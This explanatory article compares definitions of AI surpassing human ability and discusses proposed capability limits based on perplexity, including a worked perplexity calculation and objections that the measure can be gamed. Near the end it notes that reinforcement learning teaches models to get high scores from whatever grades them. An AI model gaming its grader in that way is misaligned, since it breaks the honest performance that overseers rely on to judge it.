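Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes its definition, which requires AI to be more skilled than the most capable humans at a list of tasks, with the resources to run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be closer to surpassing organised humanity than to matching an employee. This milestone and the 90th-percentile one cover different ranges of work, so the 23 years between their dates don't reflect disagreement about a single event. But Anthropic's date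 is earlier even though it requires more skill than the 90th percentile, so much of the gap must come from the range of work covered or from disagreement about the pace of progress.

### Limits tied to human ability

People who write rules for AI have the same difficulty choosing a meaning of "surpass". In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

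A system with a dangerous strength could stay within such a limit if the limit applied to its average ability and it was poor at enough other things. If the limit applied to any single ability, ordinary chess programs would have exceeded it decades ago. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, instead of a list of abilities.

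Language models predict one token at a time. If a model gives the correct tokens in a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, where lower is better. Roughly, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Measuring perplexity takes few resources and no human graders. Once everyone has agreed on the text, a developer can't easily make its model look better by choosing flattering tasks. But choosing the text still means choosing a distribution of tasks, in which common kinds of writing carry the most weight.

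A rare but dangerous skill hardly affects a model's perplexity. If one token in 10,000 depended on knowing how to attack software, and the probability the model assigned to those tokens rose from 10% to 100%, a perplexity of 5 would fall only to about 4.999.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks it is easy to game. For example, a developer could make a model's predictions less confident without changing which token it ranks highest. This would usually raise its perplexity, making the model look weaker even though its top answers stayed the same.

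Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies to get more of their progress from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting on its own without making it better at predicting ordinary text. That would be a perverse result for a safety rule, since reinforcement learning also teaches models to get high scores from whatever is grading them.

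Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting text than even fairly small models of the time. Those models were far worse than people at nearly everything else, so no particular perplexity marks human level in planning, science or hacking. A limit on perplexity could still slow the growth of models in general, but it would have to be combined with separate limits on specific dangerous abilities, tested with the tools and human help that a real attacker would have.
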